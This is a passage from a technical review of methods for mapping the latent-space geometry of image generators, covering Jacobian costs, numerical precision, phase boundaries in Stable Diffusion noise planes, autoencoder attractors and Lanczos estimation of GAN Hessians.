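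A full grid has a related problem. If every axis runs from −3 to 3, almost all of the grid's points lie about 230 units from the origin at d = 16,384. Even someone with enough compute to evaluate the whole grid would use nearly all of it on codes that the model never receives in normal use.

### Latent sizes in large generators

Leeb and colleagues named NVAE as a model that response maps cannot handle. *NVAE* (Vahdat and Kautz, 2020) lists 36 groups of latent variables for its model of 256×256 face images. The groups are grids ranging from 8×8 to 128×128, each with 20 channels. Together they contain 6,005,760 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the image.

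An image with 196,608 numbers can vary independently along at most 196,608 latent directions, so at any code, about 97% of NVAE's latent dimensions have no first-order effect on the image. JᵀJ therefore cannot be inverted, and the geodesic equation no longer determines a unique path. Because the image has fewer dimensions than the latent code, computing the Jacobian also takes less computation with backward products than with forward ones.

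A model can also use fewer variables than it nominally has. Vahdat and Kautz note that groups in deep VAEs easily become inactive during training, and they adjusted it to discourage this. A deep VAE also doesn't have to be this large. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes a compressed version of NVAE that keeps 20 numbers per group at every scale. Its code has 420 numbers, whereas an ordinary NVAE with the same groups would have 17,520.

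Recent image and video generators are also far larger than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an autoencoder that shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 16 and uses 64 channels, so a 1024×1024 image becomes a 64×64×64 code with 262,144 numbers. According to the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), a factor of 8 is the common choice, and its new autoencoders use 16 or 32.

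Stronger spatial compression does not necessarily reduce d. The Qwen-Image-2.0 autoencoder has a quarter as many grid positions as one with a factor of 8 and 16 channels, but four times as many channels, so both produce 262,144 latent numbers for the same image. The smaller grid speeds up the diffusion network but leaves the metric the same size. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* explains that keeping fewer numbers makes accurate reconstruction harder, while adding channels to preserve detail makes the codes harder for a diffusion model to learn.

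*GRACE* (2026) builds on Wan2.1, a model with 14 billion parameters, and generates video clips of 81 frames at 480×832 pixels. According to *EmbodiedVAE* (2026), Wan's autoencoder divides height and width by 8, turns 4T+1 frames into T+1 latent frames, and uses 16 channels per latent position. Each clip therefore becomes 21 latent frames of 60×104 positions, or about 2.1 million numbers.

Some generators may have no compressed code. HiDream-O1-Image-Dev ranks second among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. The HiDream-O1-Image paper, cited in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), has the phrase "pixel-level unified transformer" in its title. If the model denoises pixels directly, the starting noise for a 1024×1024 colour image has 3.1 million numbers.

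| Model and output | Latent numbers | Coordinate planes | Metric at one code, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 512×512 image | 16,384 | 134 million | 1.1 GB |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, 1024×1024 image | 262,144 | 34 billion | 275 GB |
| Wan2.1, 81 frames of 480×832 | 2,096,640 | 2.2 trillion | 18 TB |
| Pixel-space model, 1024×1024 image | 3,145,728 | 4.9 trillion | 40 TB |
| NVAE, 256×256 face | 6,005,760 | 18 trillion | 144 TB |

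For the models below Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the table, writing out even the metric at one code becomes a serious storage problem.

### How model size multiplies the cost

These counts don't reflect the computation each evaluation takes, which is much greater for large models. The University of Virginia's *image generation guide* gives 32 billion parameters for the main models of FLUX.2, a family of open-weight image generators, compared with 12 billion for FLUX.1. One pass therefore takes roughly 2.7 times as much computation for the same number of image positions. FLUX.2's parameters alone take up 64 GB at 16 bits each, which leaves less memory for derivatives.

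A convolutional network's parameter count can understate its computational cost, because the network applies the same parameters at many positions. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) describes NVAE as having relatively few parameters, but estimates that it needs more than 100 billion operations to generate one 32×32 image.

Diffusion multiplies the computation again by the number of denoising steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, the same as the autoencoder code. With 50 steps, computing the Jacobian with respect to this noise takes 16,384 × 50 = 819,200 derivative passes through the denoising network for a single image. Many text-to-image systems evaluate the network with and without the prompt at each step, which doubles the number of passes.

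A study usually needs many images. Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, examined the text-to-image models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, using pools of 900 images from ordinary prompts and 900 from physically implausible ones. Full Jacobians for 1,800 images would take about 1.5 billion derivative passes even at d = 16,384. They therefore chose a random set of P perpendicular latent directions, with P much smaller than d, and estimated the change along each direction w as

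(G(z + εw) − G(z)) / ε,

where G is the whole generation process and ε is a small step. This takes P+1 generations per code. With 20 directions and 50 denoising steps, that would be 1,050 passes instead of 819,200. To measure how quickly the strongest direction rotates, Liang and colleagues repeated the procedure at neighbouring codes, and they still describe the method as computationally intensive.

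Analyzing only P random directions saves computation, but the strongest direction in their span can be very different from the strongest direction in the full d-dimensional latent space. On average, the span contains only P/d of the squared length of any particular latent direction, which is 0.12% for P = 20 and d = 16,384.

Some summaries of the Jacobian J can be estimated from a few Jacobian-vector products, without choosing a subspace. For example, if v is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the average of ‖Jv‖² equals the sum of the squared stretch factors. Hahm and colleagues used this kind of estimate to avoid building Jacobians during training. The estimate is more accurate when the stretching is spread evenly across directions. If all 16,384 factors are equal, one random vector gives the sum to within about 1%. If a single direction dominates, the typical error with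 one vector is about 140%, and reducing it to 1% takes 20,000 vectors.

#### Memory

The memory needed for forward products does not grow with the number of denoising steps. Backward products need the network's intermediate activations in reverse order, so if one step's activations take 10 GB, storing them for 50 steps takes 500 GB.

A standard remedy is to save only the noisy image between steps and recompute each step's activations when the backward pass reaches it. This reduces memory to roughly that of a single step but adds one forward pass per step. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 50 saved states take about 3 MB in total.

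Hahm and colleagues apply their geometric training penalty at individual denoising steps because, they say, applying it to the whole chain is intractable. Training with the penalty is harder than measuring a finished model because it also requires differentiating the penalty with respect to the network's parameters. For analysis, computing one product with the Jacobian of the complete chain is feasible, and the full Jacobian takes a lot of compute mainly because it requires so many of these products.

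#### Numerical precision

Finite differences need a step small enough to measure the local slope but large enough to produce a change that rounding does not hide. Suppose that the outputs, the slope and the second derivative are all about 1, and that rounding changes each output by at most η. The estimated slope then has an error of up to about

ε/2 + 2η/ε.

The first term comes from the function's curvature and the second from rounding. The best step is ε = 2√η, which gives an error of 2√η. This is 0.05% for 32-bit numbers, 4.4% for standard 16-bit numbers, and 12.5% for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits to cover a wider range. These figures include only the rounding of the final output, so errors that accumulate over many layers and steps would increase them.

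High dimension also makes small steps vulnerable to rounding. A step of length 0.1 in a random direction changes each of 16,384 coordinates by only about 0.0008. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0039 apart, so rounding leaves most coordinates of that size unchanged, and the model receives a different step from the one the researcher intended. Storing codes and computing outputs in 32-bit precision largely removes the problem, but each pass takes more compute. Jacobian–vector products don't require a step size, but rounding still affects their arithmetic.

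Curvature estimates are more sensitive to error than slope estimates because they are calculated from the difference between slopes at neighbouring points. If two slopes of about 1 each have an error of 4% and the points are 0.1 apart, the error in the estimated second derivative can reach 0.8, nearly as large as a true value of 1.

### What faster hardware cannot fix

More memory and faster processors can meet computational demands that grow in proportion to d, and often those that grow with its square. The 52 GB Jacobian of Stable Diffusion 1.5 already fits in the memory of a large server. Better hardware helps much less when demands grow exponentially. A computer a million times faster could evaluate only 1.8 times as many grid points per axis at d = 24, and less than 0.1% more at d = 16,384.

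A cleverer choice of points does not solve this in general. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, prove a lower bound for functions on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. They assume only that the function is Lipschitz, meaning here that its value never changes by more than the largest change in any coordinate. Guaranteeing an average error of at most ε, for any ε below 1/8, takes at least

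(1/(8ε))ᵈ

samples. For an error of 0.01, that is 157 samples in two dimensions and 2 × 10²⁶ in 24.

The proof defines a function f whose value at each point is the distance to the nearest sample. Both f and −f are zero at every sample, so no method can distinguish them using the data. If there are n samples, small cubes centred on them with a total volume of at most one half leave at least half of the space uncovered. There, f is at least half the side length of a small cube. The average of f is therefore at least n^(−1/d)/8, and any single answer must be wrong by at least that much for either f or −f.

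Choosing each sample based on earlier results does not help, because every result is zero. Measuring the Jacobian at each sample does not remove the exponential growth either, because a similar function can be flat around every sample.

The bound applies to methods that assume only this limit on the function's slope. A trained generator has a known architecture and known parameters, and it may have much more structure than the bound assumes, so a given model may still be possible to map. To succeed with few samples, a method must rely on some additional structure, and its results are only as reliable as the evidence for that structure.

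Smoothness usually does not stop the number of samples needed from growing exponentially with dimension. Krieg and Ullrich report that this growth persists for functions with any fixed number of bounded derivatives. It persists even for infinitely smooth functions whose derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. In 512 dimensions, it takes at least 10⁷⁷ samples to guarantee a smaller worst-case error than guessing zero everywhere. Some stricter limits on the derivatives do avoid exponential growth.

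Structure that reduces the effective number of dimensions is more useful. If the influence of successive coordinates falls quickly enough, the required number of samples grows only as a power of d. This holds even when nobody knows in advance which coordinates matter, but the known method for that case requires an impractical amount of computation because it searches a space of at least 2ᵈ dimensions.

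The important directions may also not align with the coordinate axes. Krieg and Ullrich discuss functions that depend on a single weighted sum of the coordinates. Under additional conditions, the cost for these functions does not grow exponentially with dimension. Generators with a few dominant directions, as many GANs appear to have, are a looser version of this case.

Another helpful case is a function that is a sum of parts, each depending on only a few coordinates. If each part depends on at most two, maps of all the coordinate planes through one code determine the entire function. The term z₁z₂z₃ depends on three, so these maps can fail to show it.

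The geometry may also be similar everywhere. If the metric hardly changes between codes, a researcher can measure it at a few codes and use the result elsewhere. Random sampling can check this, because the typical error of an average over n random codes shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any number of dimensions. The same fact helps when estimating the response matrix. But an average can hide rare exceptions. If an abrupt boundary lies in a region containing one code in a million, a sample of 1,000 random codes has a 0.1% chance of including one from that region.

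## Dense sampling of planes and trajectories in large models

Scattered random codes can easily miss a sharp boundary between two kinds of output, but a continuous path from one side to the other has to cross it. Researchers can therefore look for boundaries in a large model by densely sampling one plane instead of the whole latent space. If the model has an encoder, they can also decode and re-encode a code repeatedly and trace its path.

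### Sampling a plane of starting noise

Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, sampled planes in the noise space of Dreamshaper 8, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each plane, they drew three random starting noises and combined them as

z = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀) + β(z₂ − z₀),

with α and β between 0 and 1. They then rescaled z to keep it near the sphere where starting noise normally lies. At α = β = 1/3, for example, its length would otherwise be about 74 instead of 128.

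They generated 60,000 images on each of three planes, all with the same generic prompt asking for a high-quality picture. At 50 steps per image, each plane took 3 million denoising steps. Their sampler used guidance, which evaluates the network twice per step, so the network ran about 6 million times per plane. Computing full Jacobians at four codes would take slightly more denoising steps than sampling one plane.

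An evenly spaced grid of 60,000 points would be about 245 by 245, so neighbouring points would differ by about 0.004 in α or β, which is 0.7 units of latent distance before rescaling.

### From image distances to a metric

Lobashev and colleagues estimated the Fisher–Rao metric on each plane in two stages, without differentiating the sampler. Karczewski and colleagues use the same kind of metric across noise levels.

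The first stage asks where on the plane an image could have come from. Let t = (α, β) be a point on the plane, and let x′ be an image generated at t′. The posterior gives the probability of each t, given x′. To approximate it, Lobashev and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. If E(x) is the list of CLIP features of the image x generated at t, the approximation is

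p(t | x′) ∝ exp(−(N/2) ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖²),

where N is the number of images treated as evidence. Points whose images have similar features get a high probability.

This formula assumes that the features at each point follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The main experiments used a deterministic sampler, which produces only one image per point, so this variance is assumed rather than produced by the model. Under this assumption, the Fisher–Rao metric is the pullback metric JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the CLIP features with respect to α and β.

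The second stage fits a function called the log-partition function to these posteriors. It comes from exponential families, which are sets of distributions of the form

p(x | t) = exp(f(x)·t − log Z(t)).

Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the matrix of second derivatives of log Z, its Hessian, is the Fisher–Rao metric. Lobashev and colleagues proved that as N grows, the N-th root of the posterior approaches exp(−D), where

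D(t, t′) = log Z(t) − log Z(t′) − ∇log Z(t′)·(t − t′).

D is the height of log Z above its tangent plane at t′. For a Gaussian with mean t and variance 1, log Z is t²/2 and D is (t − t′)²/2. The second derivative of log Z is 1, so the metric is the same everywhere.

For the image generator, a small network representing log Z was trained until exp(−D), normalised over the plane, matched the posteriors from the CLIP distances. The network's second derivatives then served as the metric.

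They tested the approach on two physics models with known answers. One was the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins controlled by temperature and an external field. There, the approach had a root-mean-square error of 0.11 in the temperature derivative, compared with 0.48 and 0.74 for two existing methods. A trained network estimated the posterior for both models, so the test did not cover the CLIP approximation.

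### Why the theorem needs two dimensions

The method works in any number of dimensions for an exponential family. An image generator is generally not an exponential family, so Lobashev and colleagues relied on a theorem that, near any point, a smooth metric on a two-dimensional surface can be written as the Hessian of a single function in suitable coordinates.

Counting functions suggests why two dimensions are special. A metric in n dimensions has n(n+1)/2 independent entries, while a Hessian metric is determined by one function and a choice of n coordinates, or n + 1 functions in total. Both counts are 3 when n = 2. In three dimensions there are six entries but only four functions, and at n = 16,384 the counts are 134 million and 16,385.

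The theorem applies "in suitable coordinates", and it does not guarantee that α and β, the coordinates in which the method fits log Z, are suitable. In polar coordinates, the flat plane from the earlier example has a metric with entries 1 and r². No function of r and the angle has that Hessian, although such a function exists for the plane's metric in ordinary x and y coordinates. The fitted metric may therefore be only an approximation, even where the true metric is smooth.

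### Abrupt boundaries

The slope of the learned log Z changed abruptly in places on the planes of generated images. Lobashev and colleagues call the regions between these changes "phases", by analogy with phases of matter. Images within a region resembled each other. At one boundary, a tiny change in the starting noise switched the picture between a mountain and a lion.

The learned function is weaker evidence for the boundaries than the images are. Its network uses ReLU units, so its graph consists of flat facets separated by sharp edges, whatever the data. The exact second derivatives are zero within a facet and undefined at its edges. However, Lobashev and colleagues found that the regions of constant slope matched visibly different groups of images. They also applied the method to StyleGAN3 and found a single region, which suggests that the method does not create several phases in every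 generator.

When they magnified a boundary, they found images from the two sides mixed together, with similar patterns at each scale, and they describe the boundary as fractal. In the finest grid they show, neighbouring images differ by 10⁻⁵ in the plane coordinates. They report that the pattern continues down to 10⁻⁸, which they give as the accuracy of float16, the standard 16-bit number format.

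Rounding errors in small latent steps could explain much of this fine structure. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring float16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, while changing α by 0.00001 moves a typical latent coordinate by only about 0.00001. If the codes were stored in float16, about 98% of the coordinates in that range would not change, and the rest would jump by about 0.0005. Even if the boundary were smooth, these jumps could push neighbouring codes to opposite sides of it in an irregular pattern. Repeating the magnification with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers throughout would show whether the mixing is a property of the model.

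*Fractals made Practical* (2026) analyses the deterministic sampler as a system of contracting maps and derives a fractal dimension for the set of outputs it converges to. This result does not describe the boundaries between regions of starting noise.

### Jumps and thin layers

Lobashev and colleagues also conclude that the generator has a divergent Lipschitz constant at the boundaries, meaning that the change in output per unit of latent distance has no upper limit there. They illustrate this with one-dimensional data in two clusters, centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ. Halfway between the clusters, the rate at which neighbouring sampling paths separate grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

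For any σ above zero, however, the stretch is finite. In one dimension, the deterministic sampler keeps points in order, so its stretch factor is the density of the starting noise divided by the density of the data. At the midpoint this gives

σ exp(1/(2σ²)).

The factor is 3.7 for σ = 0.5, about 54,000 for σ = 0.2 and 5 × 10²⁰ for σ = 0.1. With σ = 0.2, starting noise values within 0.008 of zero produce every output between −0.5 and 0.5. A grid spaced at 0.1 would show a jump, although the map is smooth.

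Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, reach a similar conclusion for diffusion models in general. Denoising pulls a noisy state towards nearby data. If two parts of the data are almost equally close, the pull is a weighted average of two directions. The weight of the first is approximately

w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp((S₁ − S₂)/(2σ²))),

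where S₁ and S₂ are the squared distances to the two parts and σ is now the noise level. This leaves out a correction for how densely the data fill each part. As the noise decreases, the weight switches from 0 to 1 within an ever thinner layer. Sakamoto and Sakamoto stress that these switches are not literal discontinuities, since the state of the sampler changes continuously.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CCS*, found no sign of jumps in the average output change when they rotated an image's starting noise by varying amounts. For each image, they generated 24 variations at each of eight rotation amounts and measured how far the output moved in pixel distance. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a straight line explained 95.9% of the variation in the average distance for faces and 94.7% for satellite images. The researchers also proved that the output change is at most a constant times the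 noise change if the model meets certain smoothness conditions.

These results are compatible with sharp boundaries. If each of the 24 variations jumps at a different rotation, their average can still rise steadily. The bound also allows a very large constant, such as the 54,000 in the two-cluster example. The evidence therefore favours thin layers of rapid change over true discontinuities, but it does not show how common such layers are.

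Three planes from one model and one prompt are not enough to answer that question. They also show little about the shape of the regions in the full space, because two separate patches of lions on a plane may be part of one region connected through the other 16,382 dimensions.

### Dependence on image features

The map also depends on how the researchers compare images. When Lobashev and colleagues repeated the analysis with U²-Net, an image-to-image network they trained to predict α and β from the pixels, log Z was smooth and the sharp boundaries disappeared. Yet later in the same paper, they write that the "phase boundaries remained stable across all tested feature extractors" and conclude that the algorithm consistently finds the same structure.

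The two statements conflict unless the second excludes U²-Net. It may, because the paper treats training a network to predict the coordinates as an alternative to using a feature extractor. The paper does not name the other extractors on which it bases the claim, so CLIP is the only one for which it clearly documents the boundaries.

The smooth U²-Net map is not evidence against the boundaries either. The network can succeed if every image contains a trace of its exact starting noise. The posterior is then a narrow peak of the same shape everywhere, so the metric is nearly constant even where the picture changes from a mountain to a lion. Comparing images by pixel distance or LPIPS would be more informative, since both measure how much the image changes.

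In *Determinism of Randomness*, Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue that the deterministic sampling process is locally invertible, so different starting noises remain distinguishable in the output. Features such as CLIP's then map many different images to nearly the same meaning. Most small changes to the noise barely affect these features, but changes in a few directions affect them strongly. This would explain why U²-Net can recover the coordinates within a region where CLIP's features barely change.

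When Lobashev and colleagues added a small amount of noise during sampling, the CLIP map lost its sharp boundaries, while the U²-Net map kept the same geometry. The boundaries therefore depend on the generator, sampler and feature extractor together, and changing any of the three can blur or remove them.

### Paths across a plane

Lobashev and colleagues used the learned metric to find geodesics, using a chain of points much as Shao and colleagues did. The geodesics were nearly straight within a region, which agrees with the earlier results on VAEs, but they bent at the boundaries.

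The researchers compared these paths with straight lines and with geodesics from a more direct method, which estimates the CLIP pullback metric by finite differences. They measured length separately in CLIP features, in pixels and in the features of VGG-19, an image classifier.

| Measure | Geodesic from learned metric | Straight line | Geodesic from finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP length | 72.3 ± 4.0 | 73.6 ± 3.5 | 73.6 ± 4.4 |
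| Pixel length, millions | 2.77 ± 0.02 | 2.76 ± 0.03 | 2.74 ± 0.04 |
| VGG-19 length | 3.12 ± 0.16 | 3.17 ± 0.23 | 3.19 ± 0.21 |
| Mean curvature | 0.37 ± 0.69 | 0 | 1.33 ± 0.53 |

The learned geodesics were 1.8% shorter than straight lines in CLIP length, a difference of about a third of the spread between paths, but slightly longer in pixel length. Lobashev and colleagues describe their paths as on par with the alternatives, but consider them perceptually smoother based on example images.

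The finite-difference geodesics turned often and were no shorter in CLIP length than the straight lines, even though the method tries to minimise that length directly. Lobashev and colleagues attribute this to noise in the finite differences. The learned metric seems to give steadier paths. But any path from a mountain to a lion has to cross a boundary somewhere, so there may be little room to shorten it.

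### Applying the response function repeatedly

Planes show what surrounds a few chosen codes. Trajectories instead follow the response function h, which decodes a code and encodes the result. The response maps of Leeb and colleagues show a single application of h at each grid point. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues apply it many times:

zₜ₊₁ = h(zₜ).

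A code z* is a fixed point if h(z*) = z*. It is an attractor if all nearby codes move towards it, which happens when every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of h at z* has an absolute value below 1.

A stronger condition guarantees convergence from a whole region. The function h is a contraction there if

‖h(z₁) − h(z₂)‖ ≤ C‖z₁ − z₂‖

for every pair of codes and some constant C below 1. If h also keeps codes inside the region, the region contains exactly one fixed point and every trajectory in it ends there. In the linear autoencoder described earlier, h(z) = 0.9z, so C is 0.9 and the attractor is zero. After 50 rounds, a code is at 0.5% of its original distance from zero.

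Convergence slows sharply as C approaches 1. With C = 0.99, 0.7% of the distance would remain after 500 rounds, the limit that Fumero and colleagues set for large models. A small last step does not prove that a code has converged, because at this rate the remaining distance can be 100 times the length of that step.

#### The link to probability density

Fumero and colleagues relate each step to q(z), the density of real data's latent codes. They argue that the arrows point towards higher density, based on an informal theorem that the displacement h(z) − z is locally proportional to the gradient of log q(z), given local contraction and a good enough fit.

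This is exactly true in the linear example. The codes, including the encoder's noise, have a standard Gaussian distribution, so the gradient of log q is −z. The displacement is −0.1z, or one tenth of the gradient.

The formal result in the paper's appendix is weaker. It shows only that the displacement and the gradient have a positive inner product, so the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. A code can therefore move mostly perpendicular to the gradient and still satisfy this condition.

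The formal assumptions are also hard to reconcile with a useful autoencoder. They require h to contract across a single convex region that contains all the fixed points. A contraction moves any two distinct points closer together, but fixed points stay in place, so there can be only one. The assumptions also require every image's code to be a fixed point, so all images would have the same code. The argument may still be a reasonable guide near one attractor, but it does not prove how a model with many attractors behaves between them.

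#### When contraction fails

Fumero and colleagues give several reasons to expect contraction in practice. Training often penalises large weights, a narrow code discards information, and training with noisy or masked inputs rewards a model for ignoring small changes. They also passed random inputs through 12 untrained vision networks and found that the outputs always varied less than the inputs.

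These tendencies are not guarantees. *Randomly initialized autoencoders* (2026) notes that an autoencoder may have no fixed points for a given set of weights, and that fixed points can appear as training adjusts the weights. Trajectories can also end in a cycle, repeating the same sequence of codes forever. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026), which studies networks trained on the Ising model, points out that repeatedly applying a network in a finite space must lead to either a cycle or a fixed point. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so this applies to any trajectory that stays within bounds, although the cycle may be too long to observe.

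### Attractors in small autoencoders

The idea of finding attractors by repeatedly feeding a network's output back in as input came from research on memorisation. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020) trained an autoencoder on 500 small photographs until it reproduced them almost perfectly. They checked the Jacobian at each photograph and found that all 500 were attractors. Iterating the network could restore a partly covered photograph. When they started from 40,000 other photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, they found no additional attractors.

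Two-dimensional data made a complete map possible in one study, which trained a network on six points, started trajectories from 10,000 positions on a grid and coloured each position by where its trajectory ended. The boundaries between colours did not follow ordinary distance, so a trajectory did not always end at the training point nearest its start.

Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on far more images, using handwritten digits, clothing images and small colour photographs, with latent codes of 2 to 512 numbers. They followed trajectories from the training images and compared each decoded attractor with its closest training image. Models with codes of 2 to 16 numbers had attractors that closely resembled training images, but these models reconstructed new images poorly. With longer codes, the resemblance weakened and reconstruction of new images improved.

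They interpret the resemblance as memorisation caused by too little capacity, in contrast to the excess capacity in the 2020 experiments. However, they measure resemblance by the cosine similarity between images, and a blurred average digit can score highly against many real digits, so a high score alone does not show that the model stored a particular image.

They also followed one digit model with 128 latent dimensions through training. Early on, every trajectory ended at the same attractor. The number of attractors then grew, and those reached from random noise became more like those reached from training images. The trajectories remained different, so they still carried information about where they had started.

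### Attractors in larger models

For a larger test, Fumero and colleagues used the Stable Diffusion autoencoder. They started from 4,096 random noise codes, matching the latent dimension for a 256×256 image, and decoded and re-encoded each one up to 500 times. This takes at most about 2 million round trips.

The decoded attractors looked like textures and geometric patterns, not recognisable objects. To test whether they contained useful information, the researchers tried to rebuild the codes of real images as weighted sums of a few attractors. They used 500 images from each of six datasets, including satellite photographs and microscope images of tissue. Attractors gave lower errors than the same number of random perpendicular directions on all six datasets.

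Fumero and colleagues conclude that attractors can be used to recover information stored in the model's weights without input data. But random directions are a weak baseline, because the codes of natural images have regular spatial patterns, which almost any set of smooth patterns should represent better than noise does. Comparing the attractors with simple waves, or with the principal components of real image codes, would show whether the attractors contain anything more specific to the model.

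A second experiment used trajectories to detect unfamiliar images. The model was a masked autoencoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The researchers found the attractors for 2,000 ImageNet images and scored each new image by the average distance between its trajectory and the nearest of these attractors. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method misclassified as ImageNet images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images.

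| Source of unfamiliar images | Trajectory score | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, scenes | 29.6 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 91.8 |
| Places365, scenes | 29.9 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 91.6 |
| Textures | 25.9 | 43.0 | 34.5 | 98.4 |
| iNaturalist, plants and animals | 29.9 | 31.0 | 86.4 | 99.2 |

The trajectory score made the fewest mistakes on all four datasets, but on iNaturalist it led Mahalanobis distance by only about one percentage point. Mahalanobis distance is a simple measure of how far an image's features lie from the average, relative to their usual spread. The nearest-neighbour method averaged over 2,000 neighbours and ranked the images worse than chance on both scene datasets, so it was a weak comparison. None of the alternatives measured the distance from an image's first code to the same attractors, so it is unclear how much the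 repeated rounds contribute.

Fumero and colleagues also tried two image encoders that come without a decoder, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, using decoders that other researchers had trained for them. Over 300 rounds, the steps shrank until around round 150, then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the codes had reached a region of near-fixed points or were still contracting extremely slowly. A cycle would also keep the steps from shrinking to zero.

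### What trajectories leave out

A trajectory takes the same number of network evaluations per round whatever the latent dimension, which makes this approach practical for large models. It identifies an endpoint but doesn't show how far the basin (the set of codes that lead to the same attractor) extends. If two starting codes end at different attractors, their trajectories show only that a boundary lies somewhere between them.

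Random starts can also miss small basins, just as random samples can miss rare boundaries. With 4,096 starts, the chance of finding a basin that contains 0.001% of the starting distribution is 4%.

For a diffusion model, the largest gap is that the autoencoder's attractors do not show how the sampler turns noise into a picture, because the autoencoder only compresses and restores images. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) explain that the method of Fumero and colleagues does not carry over directly because turning an image completely into noise erases it, so denoising that noise produces an unrelated image. Sharma and Martiniani instead added a limited amount of noise to the compressed image, denoised it and repeated the cycle.

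In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the result depended on the amount of noise added. Small amounts led to almost uniform images or oscillating patterns. With much more noise, one run of 10,000 cycles stayed for over 2,000 cycles on a room with a yellow chair, then moved to another room with a white couch. Earlier research had traced both scenes to duplicated training images. Every cycle adds new noise, so even a long-lasting scene can eventually be replaced by another. The autoencoder's attractors were textures and patterns, and did not reveal these rooms.

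## Measuring the main directions of change in GANs

Planes and trajectories leave most latent directions unexplored. Another way to avoid the full grid is to find the few directions that change the image most at one latent code, then check whether they also have large effects at other codes. Researchers developed this approach around 2020, when many of the best image generators were GANs.

For this approach to work, only a few directions can have a large effect on the image, and the geometry has to be similar throughout the latent space. Wang and Ponce tested both conditions in seven image GANs, with latent codes of 120 to 4,096 numbers.

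### A metric from an image distance

Wang and Ponce start from LPIPS, the perceptual image distance. Let φ be the vision-network features that LPIPS compares, and let z₀ be the code under study. Half the squared distance between the image at z₀ and the image at a nearby code z is

q(z) = ½‖φ(g(z)) − φ(g(z₀))‖².

This function is zero at z₀ and rises in every direction that changes the image. Its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, measures how steeply the function rises in each direction.

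Differentiating q twice gives JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the code, plus a term multiplied by φ(g(z)) − φ(g(z₀)). That difference is zero at z₀, so the Hessian H equals JᵀJ at that point. H is therefore the pullback metric for perceptual distance. The same calculation works for any image distance that software can differentiate.

For these GANs, the choice of distance made little difference. Wang and Ponce recomputed the metric at 100 codes in each of three models, using pixel distance and SSIM, a formula that compares local image structure. The entries of the new matrices had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with those of the LPIPS matrices. The choice mattered much more for a GAN that generates sound, where the metrics based on waveforms and spectrograms had a correlation of only 0.53.

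### Finding the leading eigenvectors

A Hessian–vector product Hv shows how the gradient of q changes along a direction v. Automatic differentiation can compute it by backpropagating through the gradient calculation. Finite differences can approximate it for a unit vector v as

Hv ≈ (∇q(z₀ + εv) − ∇q(z₀ − εv)) / (2ε).

Wang and Ponce found that a finite-difference product takes less time but is less accurate, so the search for eigenvectors needs more products.

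The simplest search, power iteration, multiplies a random vector by H again and again. Each multiplication enlarges the part of the vector along the leading eigenvector more than the rest. Lanczos iteration gets more out of the same products by keeping the earlier vectors:

1. Start with a random unit vector v₁ and compute Hv₁.
2. Subtract the part of the result that lies along v₁, and scale the remainder to length one to get v₂.
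3. Compute Hv₂, subtract the parts along v₁ and v₂, and continue in the same way.
4. After k products, find the eigenvalues of the k × k table T with entries vᵢᵀHvⱼ. The largest ones approximate the largest eigenvalues of H.

A 3 × 3 matrix H with 100, 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is a useful example because its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. If the starting vector is v₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, the first product is Hv₁ = (100, 4, 1)/√3, and v₁ᵀHv₁ = 35. Subtracting 35v₁ from Hv₁ leaves (65, −31, −34)/√3, which has length 45.98. Scaling this to unit length gives v₂ = (0.816, −0.389, −0.427), and the second product, Hv₂, gives v₂ᵀHv₂ = 67.41.

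The rows of T are therefore (35, 45.98) and (45.98, 67.41), and its eigenvalues are 99.95 and 2.45. The corresponding estimate of the leading eigenvector is (0.9998, 0.016, −0.015), very close to the correct vector (1, 0, 0). Power iteration with the same starting vector and two products estimates the top eigenvalue as 99.84.

The other estimate, 2.45, lies between the true values of 4 and 1, because two matrix-vector products are too few to separate them. Lanczos iteration generally finds large, well-separated eigenvalues first. That suits GANs, because directions with tiny eigenvalues hardly change the image and their exact order doesn't matter.

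Wang and Ponce timed the methods on a GTX 1060, a consumer graphics card. Their table has no unit, but the times are probably in seconds, because elsewhere in the paper they report 12 seconds for a full Hessian in BigGAN's noise space.

| GAN | Latent dimension | Full Hessian | Lanczos, automatic differentiation | Lanczos, finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 120 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 6.9 |
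| BigGAN | 256 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 67 |
| PGGAN | 512 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 61.2 |
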